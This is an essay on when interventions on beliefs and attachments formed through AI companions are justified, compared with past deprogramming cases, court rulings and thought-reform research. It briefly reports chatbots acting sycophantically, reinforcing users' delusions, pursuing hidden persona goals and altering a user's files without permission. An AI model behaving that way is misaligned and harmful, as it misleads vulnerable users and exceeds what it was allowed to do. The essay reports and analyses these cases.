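# When is it legitimate to intervene on beliefs and attachments shaped by AI relationships?

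## AI relationships and the kinds of intervention

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for a continuing personal relationship, whether as a friend, confidant, mentor or lover. Some people use products sold for this purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, and others make a companion out of a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. Some companion apps have tens of millions of users, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) cites a 2025 poll of Americans in which about 16% of adults had an AI companion.

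Some of these relationships leave people with new beliefs or deep attachments that those around them object to. Relatives, clinicians, governments and providers have begun to step in, sometimes against the user's wishes. Providers are the companies that run the AI systems and can change them, limit them or switch them off. An intervention is a deliberate act by someone else to change a person's belief or attachment, or to cut off what sustains it. Families faced a similar question in the 1970s, when some hired "deprogrammers" to press a son or daughter into leaving a new religious group.

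Researchers define "AI companion" differently. Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, reserve the term for systems designed mainly for companionship, and *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) similarly defines it by the social roles a product offers. Defining companions by design or offered role gives regulators a clear list of products, but it misses much of what people do with chatbots. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 202 heavy users, half of them on ChatGPT and half on Replika, and interviewed 30. Some used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant, and some used Replika as a writing assistant. Bengio and colleagues note that people also form relationships by accident with chatbots they had opened to get work done. A definition based on use covers these cases. The law has moved partway towards one.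 The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) covers any system capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over repeated interactions, but exempts bots that businesses use only for purposes like customer service.

### What keeps the relationship going

A language model, the part of a chatbot that produces the text, generates each reply from scratch. The surrounding software gives it text containing the recent conversation, some instructions and any saved notes. The model computes a plausible continuation, and the exchange does not change the model. A relationship needs more continuity than that. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) argues that companionship involves adapting over time, which a string of separately agreeable replies does not achieve.

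Memory supplies much of the continuity. The software saves facts and impressions from earlier conversations and adds the relevant ones to the model's input, so a reply on Thursday can mention Monday's hospital appointment. The persona is a text file describing the companion's name, age, history and manner of speaking, which the software loads when a session starts. Fabes and colleagues point out that the same model can underlie both a companion with an elaborate life story and one with no name.

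A persona can also include goals. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion called Day, gave it conversational goals, and let 22 adults chat with it for a month before revealing those goals. Some participants felt pushed when Day kept pressing them about their feelings, and one concluded that Day had a mind of its own.

The agreeableness comes from training. Developers ask people to compare possible replies, train a second model to predict which ones people prefer, and then adjust the chatbot towards replies that the second model scores highly. People fairly often prefer a well-written reply that confirms what they already think to a more accurate one, so the chatbot learns to produce confirming replies. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. Fabes and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and others that found it in all five assistants examined.

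Fabes and colleagues also argue that both parties to such a relationship change, the person in their nervous system and the companion only in files that somebody can edit. This is a large asymmetry for anyone considering an intervention. Whoever controls the files can rewrite the companion in an afternoon, but the person will return that evening expecting the companion they knew the day before.

General chatbots are also turning into agents, programs that give a model lasting memory, tools such as email or a web browser, and a timer that starts it when nobody has typed anything. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines the code of twelve such open-source projects. In the companion add-on dylan-heartbeat, the timer wakes the model after a spell of silence, and whatever the model writes goes straight to the user's phone unless it produces a specific marker for "no action". In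 another companion, Miru, the model's instructions describe a long absence as a possible sign of coldness. Assistant programs built from the same parts mostly use the user's absence to tidy their records. Feng and colleagues did not run the software, and they left out commercial products whose code they could not inspect, so how common such settings are in the big apps remains unknown.

Fabes and colleagues attribute a companion's unprompted "thinking of you" to an outside scheduler that composes a prompt on the model's behalf, so the message does not show that anyone was thinking. Yet people who set up the scheduler themselves can know this and still feel that someone is there. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions, six of them with no earlier programming experience. One had mentioned in passing a school she regretted never attending, and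 on a later timed wake-up her agent looked up the school's website. She said that the waking was programmed, but that what he did with it was his own decision. A relative who hopes to end a relationship by explaining how the software works may find that the user already understands it.

### Belief, attachment and conduct

Outsiders who say that a relationship with a chatbot has gone too far may be objecting to a false belief, an attachment, or something the person has done. The distinction matters because a good argument against one of these often doesn't apply to the others.

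A chatbot user may come to believe that he has a cosmic mission. In CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, ChatGPT users describe delusions of this general kind, which the chatbot encouraged. The press calls this "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. The more careful term is "AI-associated delusion", meaning a delusion that arose or grew during heavy chatbot use. A belief about the world can be wrong, and an outsider can at least try to show that it is.

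Love for a companion cannot be false in the way a belief can. The Reddit community studied in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) has a rule against discussing AI sentience, and its members describe real feelings for partners they understand to be artificial. Manoli and colleagues also interviewed users who were deeply attached to a chatbot but firmly denied that it had human qualities. Fabes and colleagues, however, think many users wrongly infer that the companion has changed and come to care. If so, some attachments rest on a false belief and might weaken if that belief did. But an outsider has to establish this for the particular user, because someone who says they love a companion and know it is software has expressed no false belief to correct.

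The available estimates also cover belief and attachment separately. Bengio and colleagues report OpenAI's estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment and about 0.07% show signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. With some 700 million weekly users, that was roughly a million people with signs of attachment and 490,000 with signs of crisis. OpenAI based both figures on signs in its platform data. No clinician examined these users, and the figures don't show whether the chatbot caused the attachment or the crisis.

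Relatives usually notice conduct first, such as an emptied account, untaken medication or unanswered calls. Conduct can follow from a belief. Prada (2026), in *ChatGPT Allegedly Told a Man Experiencing Delusions That He Was Jesus*, reported a lawsuit in which a Californian alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his religious delusions during a manic episode, before he attempted suicide. Conduct can also follow from an attachment, as when someone drops old friends to spend evenings with an AI companion. Sometimes it has nothing to do with the chatbot, since people also stop taking medication because of side effects, and some have good reasons to avoid their families. Conduct is therefore the easiest of the three to prove, but it is a poor guide to its own cause.

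Agents complicate this further, since the companion may place the order itself. One of Feng and colleagues' interviewees lets her agent order takeaway food but makes it ask her before it pays. Another restricted her agent to read-only access after finding that it had altered files on her computer. If the concern is spending, limiting what the software can do may make it unnecessary to restrict the person.

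### Interventions in order of force

The force of an intervention, as the word is used here, depends on how little room it leaves the person to refuse.

Of these interventions, talking leaves the user the most choice. If a sister asks questions over dinner or a therapist brings up the relationship, the user can change the subject. Exit counselling is also a form of talking. It is meant to help a person reconsider a group or a belief, and the person is free to leave the talks.

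Another kind of intervention changes what the AI says. The user keeps a companion, though perhaps not the same one, and usually has no say in the change. California requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that they are talking to software. New York went much further on 28 October 2026, as ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reported. According to Brinsa's *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026), the law restricts twelve categories of features for users under 18, including simulated emotion, flattery and the reuse of something the child confided earlier. The New York State Senate's bill text also lists any output implying that the companion has a personal relationship with the user. For a child who already has such a companion, this comes close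 to removing it, even though the app stays on the phone. These changes can also be covert. A user knows when his sister is trying to persuade him, but he may never learn that somebody has edited his companion's instructions.

A third course is to alert another person. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults* that in May 2026 OpenAI began offering adults a feature it had previously limited to teenagers' accounts linked to a parent's. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, the user names one adult, who must accept within a week. If automated monitoring then detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and encourages the user to get in touch with them first. The user's advance consent makes this a mild intervention. Sending the same alert to a relative the user had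 never named would be much more forceful, because the disclosure could not be undone.

Limiting or removing access restricts or ends the relationship itself. Character.AI limited users under 18 to two hours a day, then ended their open-ended chats. Psychiatric Times describes forums full of panic and grief in response. Adults have also lost companions, sometimes through a decision that had nothing to do with them. Manoli and colleagues recall that OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025 and temporarily restored it after widespread complaints.

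Beyond this point an intervener takes over part of the person's life outside the chat. Parents can do this to a child on their own authority. Doing it to an adult generally requires a court order, such as a conservatorship (called guardianship in many places), which gives another adult legal power over the person's property, or over personal matters such as where to live and whom to see. The most forceful step is custody and treatment, as when a hospital detains and medicates someone without their agreement. Deprogrammers who locked people in motel rooms used comparable force without legal authority.

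This ranking leaves out how many people an intervention reaches. A psychiatric hold confines one person, while a provider that retrains its model may alter millions of relationships overnight without using physical force on anyone.

Reach depends largely on a separate choice, whether to act on the person, the AI system or the provider. The same worry about the same user can lead to any of the three. A brother can talk to the user, someone with access to the account can delete memories or rewrite the persona, and a legislature can regulate the company. American states have mostly chosen to regulate the company. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, find that all twelve laws they compare require providers to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a protocol for talk of suicide. Acting on the provider spares the user a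 confrontation, but it also affects people nobody was worried about. Brinsa, for example, reads New York's law as giving every user the child's version until they prove that they are adults. Acting on the provider also gives less control over companions that users assemble for themselves, like those of Feng and colleagues' interviewees, because the provider can change the underlying model but the persona and memories may be stored on the user's own computer.

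### Three invented users

Three invented people will serve as test cases, each with real counterparts.

A 74-year-old widower has spent his evenings for the past two years talking to an AI partner on a companion app. He knows that it is software, can afford the subscription and has lunch with his daughter every Sunday. She finds the relationship humiliating and wants it stopped. He has formed an attachment without any identifiable false belief or harmful conduct. Users like him appear in the research. *Technically Love* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts about human-AI romance, sorted 200 posts, about 6% of its material, into a group of openly affectionate accounts, some of which described explicitly positive and stable relationships. Complaints and worries were more common.

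The rescuer is 41 and started using a general chatbot for work. He now believes that it is a conscious mind, that its provider holds it captive and that he must free it. He has spent more than half of his savings on computers to house it, and his brother has seen the receipts. He says he has never thought more clearly. His case resembles those in *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026), which relays a report in *The Verge* that chatbots told users the machine was trapped or awakening and that they shared a mission with it. This is commentary on a news story, so it is weak evidence of how often such conversations happen.

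The third user is a 15-year-old girl who role-plays with a companion for several hours a day and has stopped seeing her friends. She knows the companion is artificial. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had marked as probably written by teenagers, and found accounts of companions taking the place of other people. Posters who knew the companion was artificial still felt guilt or grief. The girl's parents have an authority over her that the widower's daughter lacks over him, but they still have to decide whether taking away her phone is right.

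Each of these families could intervene now. Whether they should depends first on who they are, since a brother, a psychiatrist and a provider do not have the same standing to interfere. It also depends on what they can prove about the belief or attachment, and with how much certainty. The means matter too, because evidence that justifies a difficult conversation may fall far short of justifying confinement in a locked ward. Finally, they need to know how the user and the relationship could recover if the intervention turned out to be a mistake.

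## Deprogramming and how courts judged it

Deprogramming means pressing a person to give up a belief or leave a group, usually while holding them against their will. It began in the United States in the early 1970s, when young people were joining new religious groups such as the Hare Krishna movement, the Children of God and Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church. Some left college, gave the group their money and lost touch with their families. Many were legally adults, so their parents had no authority to bring them home.

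Ted Patrick, who devised deprogramming, had no professional training in psychology. He was working on community affairs for the governor of California in 1971 when members of the Children of God approached his son. Patrick pretended to join the group to see how it operated, founded an organisation for worried parents and eventually gave up his job to deprogram full time. He believed that recruiters hypnotised people with brain waves projected from their eyes and fingertips. There was never any evidence for this, but it led him to think that converts could not reason until something shocked them out of the trance, and that this took force.

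### How a deprogramming went

Relatives, usually parents, hired the deprogrammer. Patrick put his average fee at $1,500 in 1976 and $10,000 in 1979. Some teams pulled converts off the street into a van. Carol Giambalvo, who worked in the 1980s for the Cult Awareness Network, the best-known American organisation opposed to such groups, said deprogrammers more often detained people in their own homes, or in a cabin or motel room. Guards watched the exits, and Patrick would threaten never to let the captive go.

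Patrick's associate Sylvia Buford described how the conversation should then proceed. The deprogrammers began by attacking the authority of the group's leader, and some burned his picture in front of the convert. They contrasted his teaching with his behaviour, asking for instance how a man who exploited his followers could preach love. Relatives sat in the room, and the deprogrammer would point to their distress. This could go on for days, sometimes with little food or sleep, until the convert reached a breaking point and began to doubt. The convert would then start complaining about the group, and would finally side with the deprogrammers and think like an opponent of the group.

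This procedure is an unreliable test of what captives believe. Those who learn that they will be freed only if they change their minds have every reason to pretend they have, and observers can't easily tell a faked breaking point from a real one.

Nobody kept count of deprogrammings. Patrick said he had taken part in more than 1,000 by 1976 and more than 2,000 by 1980, but he had a service to sell. Other deprogrammers, many of whom he had trained, worked alongside him. Their targets came to include political activists and a woman in a lesbian relationship. Criminal courts treated Patrick inconsistently. A Seattle judge acquitted him of kidnapping in 1974, comparing him to someone who runs into the road to save a child from traffic. In 1980 a California court convicted him of kidnapping a Tucson waitress and sent him to prison for a year.

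*Deprogramming*, a late-1970s article by the sociologists Shupe, Spielmann and Stigall, described growing sympathy for the practice among courts and legislators. Parents who wanted legal protection could ask a judge for a conservatorship over their adult child. Some judges granted these orders on very little evidence. Christianity Today's *Deprogramming Cults Fight Back* reported a suit against a Maryland judge over a secret order that declared a woman mentally incompetent without psychiatric testimony and authorised "lay persons" to treat her. In *A Diagnostic that America Does Not Need*, a follower of Moon recalls being held captive for a month in a house in Norfolk, under a conservatorship granted by a Pennsylvania judge who had never met him.

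### The Katz case

In 1977 the parents of five adult members of the Unification Church asked a San Francisco court for thirty-day conservatorships. They planned to place their children with deprogrammers connected to the Freedom Ranch, a centre in Tucson. The five appealed. The California Court of Appeal's ruling, *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977), sets out the evidence on both sides in unusual detail.

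The parents relied on a statute that let a court appoint a conservator for any adult "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons". Their lawyers argued that the church had isolated its recruits, kept them short of food and sleep, and worked on their fear and guilt, as captors had done to American prisoners in the Korean War. They called this alleged systematic remaking of a person's beliefs under pressure "coercive persuasion"; it is also known as "thought reform". Experts disagreed then, and still do, about whether religious groups practise it.

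Barbara Underwood's father testified that his daughter, who was 25, had been curious and critical before she joined the church. After four years in it, he said, she had become childlike and cared about almost nothing else. He compared her to someone under hypnosis, though he agreed that she looked healthy.

A psychiatrist and a psychologist examined the five together on the parents' behalf. The psychiatrist relied on histories from the families and interviews of about an hour and a quarter. His written opinion described all five in the same terms, saying that they gave stock answers, remembered their childhoods poorly, had short attention spans and met every remark with a childlike smile. He concluded that each had undergone coercive persuasion. He conceded that Underwood was not psychotic, had not been under hypnosis and showed no symptoms of a standard diagnosis. He also acknowledged seeing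 no sign that her mental state would worsen rapidly over the next thirty days.

The psychologist had asked the five to draw pictures, and she thought the results resembled drawings by prisoners of war. She too acknowledged that her findings did not fit any category in the standard diagnostic manual. She believed that only the therapy offered by the Freedom Ranch staff would be adequate. The ranch's director, a former church member, also testified for the parents and admitted that deprogrammers told people they could not leave.

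The five had their own psychiatrist and psychologist. The psychiatrist said that without drugs, hypnosis, captivity or some greater fear, coercive persuasion was only a speculative theory, and that the parents' experts were describing ordinary religious devotion. The psychologist gave each of the five three tests and found nothing wrong. The psychiatrist had previously testified against laws that would permit such guardianships, so he was hardly neutral, but his side had at least used formal tests. An adult facing an expert hired by parents seeking custody will probably be guarded and give careful, repetitive answers, which is a simpler explanation for much of what the parents' experts observed.

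The five also testified that nobody had physically restrained them, and Leslie Brown had once left the group and come back after four days' reflection. But they described recruiters who used another organisation's name and did not mention the church until newcomers had been there for some time.

After more than two weeks of hearings, the trial judge granted the orders without stating what facts he had found. He explained that he "could see the love here of a parent for his child" and did not have to go beyond that. But the parents' love had no bearing on whether their children could make their own decisions.

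The appeal judges quickly barred the parents from using anyone to change the five members' beliefs, but left the members in their care. Within about two weeks, Underwood, Brown and Jacqueline Katz had signed papers dropping their lawyers and accepting the conservatorships. Their former lawyers told the court they could not find out whether Underwood had signed freely. The court dismissed all three petitions, including that of Katz, after whom the case is named, and continued with those of John Hovard and Jan Kaplan. The withdrawals prove little, because a person might sign such a paper while recovering from mind control or after being worn down by relatives she could not get away from.

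The California Court of Appeal set aside the two remaining orders on three grounds:

- **Vagueness.** The judges allowed that the phrase about artful and designing persons might mean something when money was at stake, since a court can measure a loss of property. They found it too vague for the world of ideas. Advertisers and salesmen work on everyone's mind, and there is no agreed truth about religion against which a court could measure deceit.
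- **No authority in the statute.** The judges accepted that a court which believed the parents' experts could have found coercive persuasion. Even so, California law gave no warrant for taking away the liberty of an adult who was not "gravely disabled", meaning unable to provide for their own food, clothing or shelter. If coercive persuasion had left someone in need of treatment, the parents had to use the mental health statute, with its safeguards. To require less, the judges wrote, would be "to license kidnaping for the purpose of thought control".
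- **Religious freedom.** A court that tries to decide whether faith or coercive persuasion changed someone's life is already examining whether the faith is valid. The judges added that freedom of association would protect the members of a political group too.

The vagueness ruling had little lasting effect because California's legislature had already rewritten the statute. The disability test lasted longer because the new wording adopted much the same standard. The test also let judges decide whether the five could still look after themselves without deciding the hardest question in the case, which was how they had come to believe in Moon.

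Legislators in other states tried to give courts the power that the California judges had refused to recognize. New York's legislature passed bills in 1980 and 1981 that would have let courts put members of such groups under temporary guardians. Governor Hugh Carey vetoed both, saying they violated religious and other constitutional freedoms. Similar bills in Kansas, Texas and several other states never passed.

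### Does a captive's later agreement count?

Many parents had their children deprogrammed without going to court first, and some of those children later sued for false imprisonment. To win, a plaintiff must show that the defendant intentionally confined them and that they were aware of it at the time. Consent defeats the claim, so courts had to decide what counts as consent from someone being held.

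The ruling most favourable to parents was the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Peterson v. Sorlien* (1980). Susan Jungclaus Peterson was a 21-year-old student who had joined The Way Ministry, a group that raised money by selling taped courses. In May 1976 her father picked her up from college and drove her to a house in Minneapolis, where a self-styled deprogrammer named Kathy Mills was waiting. For two days Peterson lay curled up in a downstairs bedroom, crying and plugging her ears. Then her manner changed completely. Over the rest of the sixteen-day deprogramming she played softball in a park, went roller-skating and flew to Ohio, where an FBI agent asked whether she was safe. She complained to nobody. On the last day her parents asked her to sign a release from liability. She refused, waved down a police car and went back to her fiancé and The Way.

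The majority found no false imprisonment, even in the first three days. They reasoned that indoctrination had probably impaired her capacity to consent and that the deprogramming had restored it, so they treated her later cooperation as decisive. Under their rule, parents who believe an adult child's judgement is impaired, and reasonably believe the group is a cult, are not liable for limiting the child's movements if the child "at some juncture assents".

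Two judges dissented on this point. Justice Wahl recalled that the father had taken his daughter to the basement kicking and screaming, and that she had begged several people to let her go. Justice Otis thought that a captive might assent out of exhaustion, or only for long enough to regain her composure. The majority also treated the evidence unevenly, attributing Peterson's protests to the group but her cooperation to herself, largely because she had seemed "like her old self" by then. Relatives would say this whenever someone became more like the person they used to know. Her later return to The Way and her lawsuit are at least as good evidence of what she wanted as her playing softball.

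The ruling was only a partial victory for deprogrammers. The jury had found Mills and the owner of the house liable for intentionally inflicting emotional distress and awarded $10,000 in punitive damages, which the court left in place. The majority also said it did not endorse "self-help as a preferred alternative".

*Eilers v. Coy*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota in 1984, showed the limits of the Peterson rule. William Eilers, 24, belonged to a strict religious group, the Disciples of the Lord Jesus Christ. In August 1982 he was leaving a clinic on crutches with his pregnant wife when relatives and hired deprogrammers seized them. They carried him to a room with boarded windows and handcuffed him to a bed for at least two days. After resisting for several days, he pretended to agree with them. On the sixth day, as they were moving him to Iowa, he jumped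 out of the car and shouted for help.

The deprogrammers cited *Peterson* and said that Eilers had consented by the fourth day. The judge held that his apparent consent was no defence, because many captives would feign agreement out of fear or to escape. Eilers had also never had a chance to leave, whereas Peterson had walked through airports past uniformed police. On this reading, a captive's consent counts only if the captive could safely have refused.

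### When is force necessary?

Eilers's captors also pleaded necessity, the defence that someone broke the law to prevent a greater harm. Before he joined the group, Eilers wrote to his grandmother that demons were telling him to kill himself. The judge said that to use this defence, a captor must reasonably believe that physical injury is imminent, hold the person only for as long as it takes to reach the proper authorities, and use the least restrictive means of preventing the harm.

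He assumed for the sake of argument that Eilers had been in danger, but the defence still failed. The emergency might have justified holding him for the first hour or so, but not for five and a half days of argument about religion. In that time the deprogrammers had not approached the police, a court or a doctor, and they had hidden Eilers from officers who were looking for him. They also knew that a psychiatric social worker had interviewed him three weeks earlier and told his relatives that there were no grounds for detaining him.

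The deprogrammers had seized Eilers's wife at the same time. She stayed with them, left the group and divorced him, but her change of mind did not affect his claim. The judge admitted that his decision would be unpopular.

Spanish courts had been much readier to accept an emergency defence. In June 1984 police in Barcelona arrested members of a group called CEIS, after families complained that it cut followers off from their relatives and pushed them into prostitution. A judge ordered their release, but because officials had warned that they might kill themselves, he told the police to hand them to their families and suggest psychiatric care, which was to be voluntary for adults. The police instead drove them to a hotel outside the city. Hired guards kept them in their rooms behind boarded windows for three days, and in the hotel for ten days in all, while a psychologist and a psychiatrist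 allegedly deprogrammed them. Spanish courts acquitted the officials, and the country's Supreme Court called their aim "very laudable".

Seven of the captives complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which agreed to hear six of them. In *Riera Blume and Others v. Spain* (1999), the Spanish government blamed the families and the private association that had paid for the rooms. The court found that the captives had lost their liberty, and that this could not have happened without the help of the police. It therefore held that Spain had violated their right to liberty, and saw no need to rule separately on freedom of religion. As in California, the judges could decide the case without assessing the group's merits.

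Japanese families kept confining members of the Unification Church long after most American families had stopped. Toru Goto's relatives held him in a succession of apartments for more than twelve years, from 1995 until February 2008, when they put him out on the street, still a believer. Prosecutors brought no charges. Goto sued, and in 2014 the Tokyo High Court awarded him about 22 million yen against his relatives and people who had helped them. Japan's Supreme Court let the award stand the following year. His case is extreme, but it follows from the method, because captors who will release someone only when he changes his mind have no point at which to stop if he never does.

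### Loving parents and paid helpers

Parents often replied that they had acted out of love. The judge in Eilers's case held that good motives are no defence to false imprisonment. Motives seemed to matter more under an 1871 federal civil rights law against conspiracies to deprive people of equal protection, because a plaintiff must show that the conspirators were hostile to a class of people. In the Fourth Circuit's *Ward v. Connor* (1981), Thomas Ward, a 28-year-old member of the Unification Church, alleged that his parents and others had kidnapped and abused him. The trial court dismissed his civil rights claim because the parents had been worried about their son. The appeal judges revived it without deciding whether the allegations were true. They held that the law could protect religious groups, and that parents might be worried about a son and also hate his church.

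Liability of this kind later destroyed the Cult Awareness Network. Kathy Tonkin, a mother in Washington State, had left a Pentecostal church that three of her sons wanted to stay in. According to The Seattle Times' *Court Upholds Damages In Kirkland Teen's Anti-Cult Case* (1998), a volunteer referred her to the deprogrammer Rick Ross, who worked on the two younger boys, aged 16 and 13, against their will. Ross's team held the eldest, 18-year-old Jason Scott, for five days, until he faked a change of heart and escaped from the restaurant where they took him to celebrate. A criminal jury acquitted Ross of unlawful imprisonment, but in 1995 a civil jury awarded Scott nearly $5 million. The network's share was $1,087,500, according to The Seattle Times' *Supreme Court Rules Against Anti-Cult Network* (1999).

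The network said that it had never recommended Ross for Scott. By its account, reported in Christianity Today, the Washington affiliate had named him as one of several possible counsellors for the younger brothers. In *Scott v. Ross* (1998), the Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case over the objections of seven judges. The dissenters argued that the network had neither known of the abduction nor approved it, and that a few such verdicts could silence any group that relies on volunteers. That is a fair worry for anyone who runs a helpline for frightened relatives. But the majority of the original panel had found enough evidence that the volunteer was acting for the network, whose members routinely sent callers to deprogrammers, including some who used force.

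The award bankrupted the network, and opponents of its views took over its name. Deprogramming nearly stopped in North America, and most practitioners turned to voluntary exit counselling.

### The parents' best case

The parents had good reason to be suspicious, because recruiters did deceive people. Church Law & Tax's *Freedom of Religion* recounts the case of a man named Molko, who learned only on his twelfth day at a farm that his hosts belonged to the Unification Church. When he objected, a member allegedly told him that "deception was necessary" because people who knew the name tended not to listen. The Way's guide for its recruiters recommended "individuals whose resistance is temporarily lowered because of loneliness, worry over exams" and similar troubles. A parent could reasonably say that someone who joins at a low moment, under a false description of the group, and then lives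 among believers on little sleep has not made a choice that others must respect. It was also hard to tell a worried family to wait and see after November 1978, when more than 900 people died at Jonestown, an American religious group's settlement in Guyana.

The law also offered these families little. Mental health statutes covered people who were dangerous or could not look after themselves, and a lawyer for the parents in the Katz case pointed out that brainwashing was not a crime. A thirty-day conservatorship must have seemed a modest request compared with losing a child for good, especially as the convert could go back afterwards. Some converts were glad of the intervention. In the Katz case, one former member testified that a conservatorship had let him see how the church deceived people, and that he would not have chosen to leave on his own.

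This is a strong case against the recruiters but a much weaker reason to lock up the recruit. A lie told at a first dinner does not show that Underwood, after four years, was still unable to decide about a church whose name she now knew very well. Fraud and unlawful restraint are crimes, and the California Court of Appeal thought the remedy was to pursue the people who committed them. Gratitude for deprogramming is real evidence, but it comes from the people who changed their minds. A court has to decide beforehand, when it cannot know whether the person will be grateful or will be another Eilers.

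### What the rulings allow and forbid

These decisions come from different legal systems, and none is binding in all of them. They still allow relatives and others to intervene in several ways. Parents may argue with an adult child who is willing to listen, which even the dissenters in the Minnesota Supreme Court defended. Anyone may briefly restrain a person in imminent physical danger to get them to the police or a doctor. Families may seek commitment under mental health law if the person meets its conditions, and prosecutors may charge a group with fraud or imprisonment.

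Relatives may not confine an adult to change the adult's beliefs, even if they act out of love, the police help them, or the adult pretends to agree while unable to leave. The Minnesota Supreme Court made an exception for a captive who later stays willingly, but relatives cannot count on that exception when they first confine someone.

The law on minors is less settled. The dissenters in the Ninth Circuit called the forced deprogramming of minors perfectly legal if their parents agree, though the case before them concerned an adult. The California judges noted that parents in that state could not waive the procedural rights of a child of 14 or over who faced admission to a state mental hospital. The parents of a 15-year-old who role-plays with an AI companion for hours can take away her phone, but under the California rule they could not waive her procedural rights if they tried to have her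 committed to a state hospital.

The California judges also assumed that a court might restrain someone's use of property more readily than their person. The state's rewritten statute let a court appoint a conservator for the property of someone "substantially unable" to manage their finances or to resist fraud or undue influence, meaning pressure or abuse of trust that replaces the person's will with another's. Isolated lapses in managing money were not enough. Under rules like these, the brother of the man who thinks he must free a captive chatbot could not confine him to make him give up that belief. He could take the receipts for the computers to a judge and ask for an order protecting the man's remaining savings. The judge might refuse, but could decide without ruling on whether the chatbot is conscious.

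## Thought reform: can coerced belief be told apart from conversion?

The parents in the Katz case took their theory from research on prisoners. After the Communists came to power in China in 1949, they tried to remake the political beliefs of foreigners, officials and intellectuals, in prisons and in special "revolutionary universities". During the Korean War, some captured Americans also seemed to adopt their captors' views. The journalist and CIA operative Edward Hunter called this "brainwashing" and thought it had overpowered the prisoners' free will, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted in *United States v. Fishman* (1990).

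In the mid-1950s the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese in Hong Kong. The Westerners had come out of Chinese prisons, and most of the Chinese had been through the revolutionary universities. *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) describes what happened in the prisons. Interrogators accused a new prisoner of crimes and demanded a confession. Between interrogations his cellmates, who could improve their own position by reforming him, denounced him for hours. When he confessed, the interrogators rejected the confession as incomplete, and he began searching his past for acts he could sincerely call crimes. Then the treatment softened, and he spent months or years in group study and self-criticism.

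Lifton identified eight features of an environment that demands total belief:

- Milieu control: the organisers decide what people may read, hear and say, until people censor their own thoughts too.
- Mystical manipulation: the organisers stage events that look spontaneous and seem to reveal a higher purpose.
- The demand for purity: they divide the world into pure and impure, so that everyone falls short and feels guilty.
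- The cult of confession: members must keep disclosing faults, real or invented.
- Sacred science: the organisers present their doctrine as both holy and scientifically exact, which makes doubt look wicked as well as stupid.
- Loading the language: stock phrases bring every difficult question to a quick end.
- Doctrine over person: anyone whose own experience contradicts the doctrine must reinterpret the experience.
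- The dispensing of existence: the group decides whose life counts, and outsiders' lives may not.

In *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), the social psychologist Edgar Schein studied American civilians who had been in Chinese prisons and described a change in three stages. Captors "unfreeze" a prisoner by removing whatever supported his old view of himself, such as letters, friends and his professional standing. He then changes, often by copying cellmates who are further along. His new views "refreeze" because the people around him reward them. The process depends on his being unable to go home to his old supports.

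Thought reform converted few people, even with chains and years of captivity. Lifton thought the prisons had made very few lasting converts among the Westerners, and only 21 American prisoners of war refused to return home after the Korean War. Many more prisoners confessed or cooperated than converted.

### From prisons to groups people could leave

In the 1970s and 1980s the psychologist Margaret Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe applied these ideas to new religious groups. They argued that a group could overcome someone's will without force, by combining deception, fatigue, isolation and constant social pressure.

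They had some support in the original research. Singer and Ofshe (1990), in *Thought Reform Programs and the Production of Psychiatric Casualties*, point out that Lifton and Schein also wrote about people outside prisons. Schein extended his concept to anyone "constrained by physical, social or psychological forces from leaving the influencing situation". The judge in the Fishman case accepted this reading. He described a range from extreme physical coercion to wholly independent choice, and placed religious groups, college fraternities, the armed forces and Alcoholics Anonymous somewhere between.

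But a concept that covers both prisons and Alcoholics Anonymous is of little help to a court judging whether a particular member can still make decisions. The revolutionary universities are also a weak precedent for groups in California, because their students lived under a government that could imprison them.

An observer who claims coercion also has more to prove when members are free to leave. Anyone can see that a prisoner is locked in without knowing what he thinks. If a member could leave and doesn't, the observer must show that she has lost the ability to choose. The usual evidence is that she stays and sounds devoted, but this is also true of contented members.

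### Does influence without force remove free choice?

The law professor Richard Delgado made the best-known legal argument for intervening, in 1977. It can be set out in five steps:

1. Some religious groups recruit people by thought reform.
2. Thought reform leaves recruits unable to choose whether to join or stay.
3. Freedom of religion presupposes freedom of thought, so it does not protect beliefs produced in this way.
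4. Experts can tell the groups that do this from those that do not.
5. The state may therefore confine a convert for thirty days of deprogramming, after a hearing at which only the other side need appear.

The claim about experts could be challenged from the start. Anthony, in *The Fact Pattern Behind the Deprogramming Controversy*, went through Delgado's sources and found a popular book by journalists, magazine exposés and testimony to a Vermont senate committee, much of it unsworn. One article was by a doctor whose son, a Hare Krishna devotee, had twice been kidnapped by deprogrammers. Anthony found almost no research from reputable social science journals. He favoured voluntary counselling and so had his own position to defend, but readers can check his description against Delgado's citations.

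The sociologist Eileen Barker tested the claim that recruits cannot choose. For *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), she followed more than a thousand people who attended residential Unification Church workshops in the London area in 1979. The church was supposed to do its brainwashing at these workshops. About nine in ten visitors did not join. Most of those who did left within two years, so fewer than one in twenty of the original visitors were still members by then. Barker also found that those who seemed most vulnerable tended to stay away or leave quickly.

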